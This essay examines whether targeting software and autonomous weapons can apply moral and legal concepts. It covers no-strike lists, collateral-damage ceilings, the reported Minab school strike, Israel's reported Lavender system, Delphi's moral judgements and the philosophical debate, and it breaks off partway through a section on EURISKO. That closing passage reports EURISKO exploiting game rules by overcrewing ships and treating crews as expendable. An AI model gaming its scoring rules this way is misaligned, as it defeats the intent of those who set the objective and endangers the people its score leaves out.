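A no-strike list is a register of places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces must not attack. Software can enforce it without any concept of a school, by comparing the coordinates of a proposed target with those on the list. Because the software checks only coordinates, it will protect a listed school that looks like a barracks but not an unlisted one with children in the yard. Somebody has to find each site, enter it correctly and notice when its use changes.

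A collateral damage estimate forecasts the civilian harm from a particular strike. Planners work out how far the blast and fragments would reach, identify the buildings within that distance and estimate how many people would be inside. If there are four houses and the planners assume six people in each at night, the estimate is 24, which will be too low if displaced relatives have moved in.

Planners may then compare the estimate with a ceiling, above which they must seek higher approval or abandon the strike. Unlike the weight that earlier examples gave to each resident, a ceiling does not affect the ranking of strikes that fall within it, however many deaths each is expected to cause. In the earlier example, the depot is worth 10 points and stands in a street with 12 residents, while the radar is worth 7 and stands in an empty field. Under a ceiling of 15 deaths, both strikes are permissible,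 so a system that ranks targets by military value will strike the depot. Under a ceiling of 10, it will strike the radar. A deduction of half a point per resident would also favour the radar, by 7 to 4, and would continue to favour targets that endanger fewer people.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed building such rules into the weapon itself. His "ethical governor", described in 2007, sits between a robot's decision to use lethal force and its weapon. The governor withholds permission to fire by default, and grants it only if the action breaks no prohibition and at least one rule of the mission requires it. It then searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected civilian harm within a limit that depends on the target's military value. In one of Arkin's scenarios, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor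 withholds fire because a rule protects cemeteries.

The cemetery is an easy case because the governor needs only a map. A rule against shooting people who have surrendered is as easy to write, but the governor cannot apply it until another component has determined that a person is surrendering. If the sensors register only a warm shape with raised arms, the governor has to treat it as a surrender, as a man about to throw a grenade, or as unknown. Refusing to fire in every unknown case would protect more people, but not a civilian whom the robot had confidently mistaken for a fighter. Arkin's design can therefore replace a concept where a place or a time is enough to determine the right answer. Elsewhere, another component has to supply the concept, and the design specifies what should follow from it.

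Human approval can avoid this difficulty, because the approver knows what a surrender is, but only if the approver sees enough of the scene to recognise one, has enough time to think, and is free to refuse.

### Official positions on human judgement

Governments agree fairly widely that humans must exercise judgement, but they agree much less on what this involves. The ICRC quotes a UN group of government experts who concluded in 2019 that "human judgement is essential" if the use of autonomous weapons is to comply with the law. In a 2022 joint statement, 70 states called for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" by humans. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each strike.

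The word "appropriate" could cover an hour with fresh images, a few seconds with a name on a screen, or a single decision at activation. The ICRC is more specific about what commanders must assess and when, and it wants a binding treaty that includes its proposed limits. But its paper on autonomous weapons excludes decision support systems, which help humans choose targets but do not fire. A military could follow every limit in the paper and still let software influence thousands of strikes, as long as a person approved each one.

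AI developers can drop their commitments. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out designing AI for weapons, but the company removed that commitment in 2025. Palantir, which makes one of the US military's main targeting tools, leaves its customer responsible for data quality. A strike in Iran showed why this division of responsibility matters.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) attributes the strike to two US Tomahawk cruise missiles and reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Drop Site News' count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers.

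People chose the location before launch, so this was not an autonomous strike. It is a test of lists, estimates and approval, and in some ways an easy one, because a school does not move and its civilian status does not change from minute to minute.

Most public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke to the Los Angeles Times. They said intelligence staff had classified the site years earlier as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and nobody had corrected this. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, had put the Guard's naval division high on its list of targets. The school stood on land that had been part of the compound.

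Evidence of the change was easy to find. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently completed by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* cites archived copies of the school's website, which placed the school next to a Guard compound. One US analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

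Other people could have caught the mistake. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, although no rule required them. It is unclear whether a review would have exposed the error, but reviews normally included mapping the civilian surroundings and assessing whether civilians were present.

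Software's role is less certain. Centcom used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff assemble and assess targets. The officials said that staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven helped staff do in several minutes what used to take hours, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

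None of this establishes that an algorithm selected the school, that an image-recognition model examined it and mistook it for a base, or that Maven gave it a high score. The published accounts do not make clear how much of the recommendation came from software and how much from staff. Palantir told the newspaper that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. If Palantir's statement and the officials' account are both accurate, users relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

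PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet with an interest in the matter, so its version needs independent support. If the report is accurate, less blame would fall on the data, because a system flagged it as outdated and people overrode the warnings.

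The investigations have not publicly settled these points. By early March, a preliminary US review had found that US forces were probably responsible. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that a general from outside Centcom would lead a formal investigation. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". UN investigators also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

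The Pentagon has not published its full report, although officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a House committee within 30 days of completing it. For now, the explanation of how so many people missed the error comes largely from anonymous accounts.

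### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

Israel's reported use of a system called Lavender in Gaza concerns people, whose status is much harder to determine than that of a building like the one in Minab. The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the typical features of known members and looked for those features in the rest of the population. An Israeli intelligence commander's guide to building a similar machine mentions features such as frequently changing phones or addresses and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Anyone rated above a threshold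 could become a target. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but the number depended on the threshold, which one officer said his unit lowered on days when targets ran out.

The officers said that the army began to adopt Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. With a sample of 300, the sampling error would be only about three percentage points either way. A larger problem is that the check could count people as correctly identified even if they were not fighters. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry under the label "Hamas operative". Lowering the threshold would probably have raised the error rate,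 because it added people whom Lavender rated as less likely to be militants.

Human approval was supposed to catch Lavender's mistakes. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was male, usually from a voice recording, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours. The check would catch the error if a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to a son, brother or other man, which the officer said accounted for most of Lavender's errors. The approver had the concept of a civilian, but the check required him only to tell men from women.

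The officers also described fixed allowances for civilian deaths. One source said the limit for each junior militant was 20 civilians, and another said 15. A third said it started at 15, dropped to five and later rose again. He said it became very difficult to attack when the limit was five, because the target's whole family might be at home. The army reportedly authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. +972 Magazine contrasts this with the US campaign against Islamic State, in which the allowance for a low-level commander was typically zero, according to a general who helped to run the campaign.

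The Israeli army denies the central claims. Its statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom forces may attack. The army says it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It says that analysts must examine each target independently, that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm case by case, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It flatly denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

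The statement mostly describes what directives require and the officers describe what they did, so both accounts of approval could be true if officers routinely ignored the directives or met them in a few seconds. The accounts of the software are harder to reconcile. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli military data scientist described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. An article archived by the AI Incident Database quotes an earlier statement in which the army acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes army data, apparently posted online by mistake, from systems that monitored evacuations and projected the civilian harm from attacks in particular areas.

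The officers are anonymous, and their accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, but approval for automatic use reportedly came about two weeks into the war. This makes it hard to estimate how many deaths followed from Lavender's ratings. It casts less doubt on the description of the approval process, which several of the officers gave from direct experience.

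Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the press accounts with the army's, quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who argue that the purpose and result of such systems is to expand the list of targets rather than refine it. If they are right, the people who approve targets will have more to review as the software improves, and less time for each unless the army adds staff at the same rate.

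### People whom the software does not detect

Approvers can also fail because software has left someone out of the information they see. Bruun and Bo, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute writing on the ICRC's blog, give the example of a system that assesses whether civilians are near a target. If its training data include few people in wheelchairs, it may not detect them. The example is hypothetical, but many kinds of detectors perform worse on cases that are rare in their training data.

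High average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a detector finds 95% of people on foot but only 40% of people in wheelchairs. In a district with 196 people on foot and 4 in wheelchairs, it would find about 94% of the population, which might look good enough to a commander. But a collateral damage estimate based on its output would undercount wheelchair users, and an approver who saw only a total would have no reason to suspect the error.

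Bias can also make civilians look like threats. Bruun and Bo describe a system whose designers assume that prepaid phone cards are a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers use them heavily. Another system might classify any group of armed men as fighters in a place where people carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate. In these cases, an approver can at least see that a person is on the list and ask why. Someone the system has missed is not on any list, so the approver can find them only by looking independently.

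To reduce bias, Bruun and Bo suggest using data that better represent the local population, diverse teams to collect and label the data, and several layers of verification, though they accept that nobody can eliminate every bias. Making data more representative requires more information about local people, which can mean more surveillance. In Gaza, Lavender produced its ratings from mass surveillance data, according to +972 Magazine. Bruun and Bo consider the risk low where the targets are clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. These are roughly the conditions of ship defence, where there is little need to detect people.

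### Whether better data and slower approval would be enough

Defenders of rules and approval can reply that these failures have ordinary causes. The school's classification was years out of date, the approvals in Gaza took seconds, and the hypothetical detector had too few examples to learn from. On this account, armed forces should keep their lists current, give approvers more time and collect better data, none of which requires a machine to understand what a person is.

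Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) offer some support for this reply in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. Their study, for the research organisation CNA, draws on an analysis of several thousand incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. They propose software that would alert operators when people enter the area around a target, when a scene has changed since planners estimated the damage, or when operators have mistaken a civilian vehicle for the one they were tracking. It could also look for protected symbols such as the red cross, a use that Australian forces have tested in the field. A human would decide how to respond to each alert.

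The reply is persuasive for Minab. Anyone who looked at a recent image with the right question in mind would probably have recognised a school, and one analyst had already noticed the changes. Connecting that analyst's notes to the targeting database might have been enough.

Adding reviewers would have helped less if they had all relied on the same record. The Los Angeles Times lists analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews among those who traditionally take part in approving a target. If each of these six groups independently caught half of all errors, only 1 in 64 would get through. But an outdated classification that all six accepted would get through every time. Slower approval has the same limitation, because extra time helps little unless the approver spends it on new evidence.

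Militaries hope to save time, but proper reviews take time. If each review takes one person an hour, ten people working ten hours a day would need ten days to review 1,000 targets. The one person left on Centcom's team would need 100 days. A commander could avoid this delay by striking fewer targets, hiring more reviewers or handing part of the review to software. Lewis and Ilachinski doubt that militaries will give priority to protecting civilians, and they know of none that seeks new capabilities mainly for that purpose.

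The third option requires the software to have some of the concepts after all. Software can detect that a site has changed by comparing old and new images, without any category for schools. But many sites will change over nine years. If half of 1,000 targets triggered an alert, reviewers would have 500 to examine, and most of the changes might be as minor as a new garage. To put the playground at the top of the list, the software would have to distinguish it from a garage and treat the difference as relevant. After the strike on Minab, Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for factors that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Such a function has to represent the difference between a school and a naval base in some form.

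These measures can therefore do without machine understanding only when people have time to recognise civilians themselves. When events move too fast for that, the software must at least be able to recognise civilians and the places they use. It does not need to value their lives itself, provided that the people who receive its alerts do.

In the case of Lavender, that proviso is the weakest part of the reply. Better data might have reduced the reported error rate, and a longer check might have revealed that a militant's son was carrying his father's phone. But according to the officers, many of the civilians who died were not victims of mistaken identity. The army preferred to strike militants at home because they were easier to find there, and tracking software alerted officers when they arrived. More accurate tracking would have made such strikes easier. A machine with an excellent concept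 of a civilian could have counted the family correctly, and the total could still have been under 15. The officers who approved the strikes already had that concept, but someone senior to them had decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable.

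## Whether a rule can match a moral concept without sharing it

Software can enforce a ceiling of 15 civilian deaths without understanding why the deaths matter. The law of war sets no such number and leaves the attacker to judge when civilian harm would be "excessive". Philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone who doesn't understand the point of a moral concept could still apply it to the right cases. If so, a machine might learn to recognise excessive harm from examples, much as it learns to recognise trucks. If not, any substitute for the concept will eventually fail on a case that a conscientious officer would judge correctly.

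### Thick concepts and the outsider

"Good" and "wrong" evaluate an action but describe little about it. "Cruel", "generous" and "tactless" do both, since plenty of bad acts are not cruel. The philosopher Bernard Williams named such concepts "thick" in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he held that their use depends on how the world is and often gives people a reason to act. "Excessive", as the law uses it, is close to a thick concept. A strike that harms no civilians cannot cause excessive civilian harm, and anyone who calls the harm excessive also condemns the strike. "Direct participation in hostilities" reads more like a plain description, but it determines which civilians soldiers may attack.

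Some thick words look easy to turn into rules. In 1958 Philippa Foot proposed that something is rude if it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. "Cruel" is harder. A guard who beats a prisoner, a teacher who mimics a pupil's stammer and a son who lets his mother believe he is dead may all be cruel, but it is difficult to say what they have in common without using "cruel" or a similar word.

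John McDowell built an argument on this difficulty in 1981. Suppose someone could split a moral concept into a neutral description, which fits exactly the cases the concept covers, and an attitude towards those cases. An outsider could then learn the description, ignore the attitude and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought that no outsider could do this, so he concluded that nobody can split the concept this way. The encyclopedia's example is someone who cannot enter, even in imagination, into the sexual morality behind the word "lewd". That person might memorise every act that a community has called lewd and still not know whether the community would call the next one lewd.

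McDowell's argument has to rule out any non-evaluative description that matches the use of a moral concept, even one that doesn't define it. People used the word "water" long before anyone knew that water is H₂O, so a description can match the use of a word without being part of what speakers mean by it. A machine that learns from examples searches for this kind of match. To show that the search must fail, McDowell's defenders need a stronger thesis, known as shapelessness: the cases that a moral concept covers share no real similarity that anyone could pick out in non-evaluative terms.

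Critics have disputed the argument on several grounds. Stephan Burton suggested in 1992 that a word such as "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The concept then has separate evaluative and neutral parts, but the neutral part covers too much, because putting oneself first is often harmless. An outsider or a machine that learned only the neutral part would still misapply the word. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain both shapelessness and the observations that motivate it. On that account, moral concepts need not be any harder for a machine than other untidy concepts.

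The outsider in McDowell's argument doesn't understand the moral concept, but an outsider could also understand it and disagree with it. An atheist anthropologist who has lived in a village for years may predict very well what the villagers will call blasphemous, without thinking that blasphemy is wrong. So even if McDowell is right, a machine may need only a good model of why people care about lives to classify cases as they do, and it could still give lives no weight in its choices.

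### The reply from finite learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with how moral judgements depend on the facts. For example, someone learns that an action broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. They then hear that breaking the promise saved a life, and change their mind. When they hear that it also led to many more deaths, they think it was wrong again.

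*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument against shapelessness. People learn moral words, like other words such as "game", from a limited number of examples. After enough examples, they can tell whether the word applies to a new case or whether the case is borderline. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern and the learner has picked it up.

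The pattern can be a list of alternative features rather than a single common one. Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to have no feature common to all of them, only overlapping similarities. Suppose one game shares feature F₁ with a second, the second shares F₂ with a third, and the third shares F₃ with a fourth. Each of the four then has at least one of F₁, F₂ and F₃, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern too. Direct participation in hostilities might have the same form. A list of alternatives could cover firing a rifle, guiding artillery by phone and driving shells to a gun crew, even though these acts look very different.

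Tsu, who defends shapelessness, considers an objection from the philosopher Jay Garfield: if the pattern were short and clear, someone should have written it down by now, and if it is enormously complex, it is hard to see how people with limited minds could have learned it. This objection was more persuasive in 2012 than it is now, because neural networks routinely learn from examples to recognize patterns that nobody can state as a rule.

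Any finite set of examples fits many patterns, and which one a learner extends to new cases depends on which cases it already treats as similar. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, for instance, a program that grouped actions by the length of their descriptions learned far less from people's moral ratings than one that grouped them as people do. People who learn "cruel" from a few dozen cases may likewise rely on a shared sense of what hurts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore have a good argument that creatures with this sense can learn the pattern, but a weaker one that a learner without it would.

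### Two legal terms

Suppose engineers study a thousand past decisions and find that commanders called the expected deaths excessive whenever there were more than 1.5 for each point of military value. The depot from the earlier examples is worth 10 points, so a rule based on this finding allows up to 15 deaths and permits a strike that would kill the 12 residents. Then the two sides agree to a lasting ceasefire from midnight, and the ammunition cannot reach the front before then. An officer would see that destroying the depot now gains almost nothing, so 12 deaths would be excessive, but the rule still allows up to 15.

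The engineers could add a variable for when the enemy will use the ammunition. They might then discover that two of the residents run the town's water pumps, and would have to decide whether to count deaths from dirty water too. McDowell's supporters would expect these corrections never to end, and would note that each comes from someone who understands what the rule is for. Supporters of finite learning could answer that officers accept each correction as soon as they hear it, which suggests that the officers already follow a pattern that the engineers have not yet fully captured.

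Officers do not always agree, however. McDowell imagined a concept used within a "reasonably cohesive moral community", which the world's armies do not form. Israeli officers, for example, described much higher allowances for civilian deaths in Gaza than a US general described for the campaign against Islamic State. Even if a machine matched one army's use of "excessive" perfectly, that would not show that the army used the word correctly.

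Direct participation is difficult to judge mainly because it depends on hidden facts, such as the motive of the weapons thief in the ICRC's example. An outsider could quickly learn that the motive matters and still have no evidence of what it was. Values matter more in deciding what counts as "direct". A baker who feeds soldiers and a driver who brings shells to a gun crew both help an army fight. It is easier to classify a mechanic who repairs army trucks in a distant city if one knows why the law draws a line, which is roughly to spare people who are not taking part in the fighting without letting fighters pass as civilians. A machine might use this purpose to sort new cases without sharing it, as the anthropologist does with blasphemy.

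### What Delphi learned from examples

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tested how well a machine can learn moral judgement from examples alone. They trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. They chose examples over moral principles partly because abstract rules are hard to apply by machine when they conflict, as when a lie would spare a loved one's feelings. Delphi answers a short description with yes or no, or with a phrase such as "it's rude". It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

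Delphi's answers matched people's 92.8% of the time on judgements not used in its training. OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, matched them 79.5% of the time without being given any examples. Even when Delphi was trained on only a thousandth of the data, at most about 1,700 judgements, it reached 86.9%.

The researchers also wrote 259 new situations that added context to simple acts. Whenever the context shifted people's judgement, Delphi's answer shifted in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also shifted by the same amount. This is about as close as the experiment comes to McDowell's test of extending a concept to new cases, although the sample was small and the researchers chose the cases themselves.

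Delphi was better at detecting bad acts than at making finer distinctions. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that it was 94.5% accurate when it only had to separate bad acts from all others, but 80.4% accurate when it also had to separate good acts from those that are a matter of choice. Someone who wants a machine only to rule out unlawful strikes could find this somewhat encouraging.

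Delphi's weaknesses showed when the public tried unusual cases. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a demonstration website received more than four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how easily visitors drew racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. For spending on Christmas presents for one's children, Delphi rated $15 as reasonable and $15 million as acceptable, and gave a negative judgment only at $15 billion. It also had trouble with unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' example that being in a hurry never excuses running a red light.

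The Christmas presents example is the most worrying of these failures for anyone who hopes to automate judgements about what is "excessive". Delphi's answers were consistent with the idea that spending can be wasteful, but they put the limit above $15 million. A targeting system with the same defect would classify some strikes as killing too many civilians, but might do so only when deaths reached several thousand.

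High average accuracy also hid errors about particular groups. Jiang and colleagues combined 213 descriptions of people with 38 human rights, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the roughly 8,000 statements, but about 6% of those about groups such as poor, homeless and lower-class people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall figure to 0.2%, so its original answers may partly have described how the world treats these people. Delphi's answers also reflected its American sources. For example, it classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

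*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of the project, questions what the accuracy figures measure and doubts that anyone could establish that the training examples are a fair sample of situations that call for moral judgement. Some of the judgements are hardly about morality. Delphi answered, for example, that it is bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule.

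The researchers tried to fix Delphi in two ways. First, they collected public queries that it had answered badly, paid people to judge them and trained an improved version, which rejected 0.7% of the rights statements instead of 1.3%. They also built a hybrid system, because Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make on questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. The hybrid splits a situation into parts and collects Delphi's judgement of each. It also applies ten general moral principles, including one against killing, and then searches for the overall answer that leaves the fewest contradictions.

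Delphi's results support Jackson, Pettit and Smith on ordinary cases. Delphi learned from a finite set of examples to sort unseen situations roughly as many Americans do, which would be very surprising if those situations had no learnable pattern. Its results on strange cases were closer to what McDowell would have predicted. But one model's failures cannot show that no pattern exists, and the first repair suggests that some of these failures came from gaps in the data.

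Delphi's successes can't refute McDowell either, because Delphi was not an outsider. It started as a language model trained on text by people who understand why cruelty is bad, so it may have absorbed much of their outlook before it was trained on any labelled judgements. A better test would be whether a system trained only on images, distances and casualty figures could predict which strikes people call excessive. That test would also need a large set of agreed judgements, but commanders' assessments are often secret. Even with Delphi's error rate, such a system would misjudge about 72 strikes in every 1,000.

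### Taking harm verbs apart

*Machine Understanding of Harms* (Jebari and Greenberg, 2026) proposes a method between hand-written moral rules and learning from verdicts. It starts with verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison", which it treats as thick because each describes how a harm happens and also evaluates it. Analysts, assisted by a language model, work out which objects, properties, mechanisms and circumstances a machine must track to recognise and prevent each harm. For "crush", a warehouse robot might have to track which bodies can be compressed, what is moving towards them, with how much force, and whether they have room to escape. The robot could then stop in time without any general idea of suffering.

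The abstract presents this as a way to discover the relevant features and describes how analysts could apply it with current technology. It reports no trial in which a robot using the features harmed fewer people than one without them. The approach seems most promising for physical accidents, where the physical mechanism largely determines whether someone is harmed. Even there, someone has to handle the exceptions. A nurse who punctures a vein to take blood does the patient no wrong, and a drug dose that cures an adult may poison a child.

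Jebari and Greenberg avoid McDowell's argument because people who already understand harm make these distinctions, and the machine only has to follow them. That may be enough for many engineering purposes. But the verbs describe what happens to one body at a time. They could help a system forecast how many residents a collapsing building would crush, but they would not settle whether 12 crushed residents are too many to justify destroying one depot.

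### Doing the right thing for no reason

Suppose engineers build a weapon whose decisions match those of a conscientious officer in every case. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that its decisions would still be morally deficient. They hold that anyone who kills in war ought to do so for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all. They also doubt that such a match is possible, because they think no list of rules can capture moral judgement.

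Purves, Jenkins and Strawser give the example of a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He attacks only lawful targets and never causes excessive harm. He behaves exactly as a good soldier would, but most people would find something seriously wrong with his conduct and would be uneasy about an army that knowingly sent him. A machine bears nobody any ill will, so a closer comparison is a soldier who feels nothing about the people he kills. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only that the machine's decisions fall short in this one respect, so its advantages could still outweigh the defect.

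Peter Asaro, another philosopher, argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill. On his view, a human must judge in each case whether killing is legitimate, much as a court must hear a defendant before it convicts. A process that produces the correct output without considering the case treats the person's life arbitrarily and violates their dignity.

Robert Sparrow's objection, first published in 2007, is that fighting a just war requires someone who can justly answer for the deaths. If an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, there may be no such person. Its programmers may have warned that it could err, the commander may have had no way to foresee what it would do, and punishing the machine would be pointless. In 2016 he added an argument about respect, that whoever kills an enemy still owes him some minimal recognition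 as a person. Responsibility can also be hard to assign when humans approve every strike, as the dispute over who should have caught the error at Minab suggests.

### Heller's answer, and the reply to it

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller answered objections of this kind in a 2023 article. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) describe his argument at length in order to dispute it. When it comes to complying with the law of war, Heller writes, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He thinks the critics idealise human soldiers by writing as if only humans had morality, suffered, took risks and could kill with dignity. Real soldiers, he argues, cling to first impressions, neglect background statistics, look for evidence that confirms their beliefs and rely on stereotypes.

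Heller also rejects the idea that an autonomous weapon decides to kill as a person does. People decide which kinds of target it will attack, so on his account it carries out human intentions, even if nobody can know each target in advance. Armies have long accepted this uncertainty, as in "reconnaissance by fire", where soldiers shoot at a place where the enemy may be without having identified anyone there. Heller's most forceful point is that an objection based purely on duty would forbid autonomous weapons even if they led to fewer civilian deaths and less needless suffering.

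Schwarz and Renic reply that no critic they know of bases their argument on humans being good. A soldier who fires into a wood without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it, whereas a machine has no conception of the value of life. They argue that the law of war developed around flawed people who have that understanding, so it makes no sense to judge soldiers and machines by the same standard of effectiveness. They also object to Heller's claim that identifying combatants and recognising surrender involve "little more than object recognition".

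Schwarz and Renic also doubt his prediction about casualties, because he compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. His evidence that machines recognise things well includes a technology company's claim of 94.78% accuracy and a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. On a battlefield, the data are worse and the enemy hides. They point instead to how militaries already use targeting software, citing an account of the US programme Project Maven in which one person could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

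Schwarz and Renic accept that better data and hardware will probably solve some of these practical problems, and a well-run field trial would be more informative than a company's claims or general scepticism. Their moral objection would still hold after a successful trial, but it also applies to human decisions. If someone must understand a killing and take responsibility for it, the officer who spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male did very little of either. An army could keep a human in charge of every strike and still fail to give people the consideration they are owed.

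### What a lower death toll leaves unanswered

Suppose an army would kill 12 civilians in a month if soldiers chose its targets, and 8 if autonomous weapons did. Heller would count four lives saved. Asaro would still ask whether anybody had considered the lives of the other eight before the weapons killed them, and Sparrow would ask whether anybody could be held responsible for their deaths. The eight were owed that consideration and accountability even though four others were saved. The objection would still apply if the weapons killed only soldiers, who are persons too.

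Better classification would not answer the objection either. Designers could also give each resident a weight in the score, so that the presence of people changed what the system did. Some philosophers might count this as acting for a reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would not, because on their view a number in a score is not regard for anyone. The disagreement is about what it takes to have reasons, and a weapon's record in the field is not evidence for either side.

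Civilians might side with Heller. Someone who did not know whether they would be among the dead would face a lower risk from the autonomous weapons, and could sensibly prefer them. But people can prefer an arrangement and still be wronged by it. For example, a defendant might choose to be tried by lottery if it convicted fewer innocent people than juries do, but an innocent person it sent to prison could still complain that nobody had heard the case.

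## What happens when a military score leaves people out

Heller's prediction that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do depends on the weapons' scoring rules. He might be right if a weapon lost points for civilian deaths, but a weapon that earned points only for destroyed trucks would spare civilians only by luck. Armies rarely publish these rules, so the evidence comes from a war game, a simulated dogfight, a thought experiment and two wars in which armies scored their own soldiers.

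### EURISKO's fleet

In July 1981 a fleet designed largely by a computer program won a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had written the program, EURISKO, to discover useful rules of thumb by experiment. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and had to choose about 50 features of each ship, such as armour and fuel.

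*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of the program, lists the 146 concepts he entered by hand for the game, including lasers, fuel and agility. People appear only as part of a ship, in a few concepts such as damage to the crew and damage that kills troops.

EURISKO simulated battles between fleets and looked for differences that might explain who won. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the number of battles at about 10,000. EURISKO rated weapons and other features from 0 to 1,000 according to how useful they had been. For example, the rating of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them.

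Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. After four exchanges of fire in a typical battle, EURISKO had lost 50 ships and the enemy had one left. These losses did not affect later battles, because the tournament restored the winner's fleet before the next one.

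EURISKO's designs also treated crews as expendable. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100 and the ship could fight as before.

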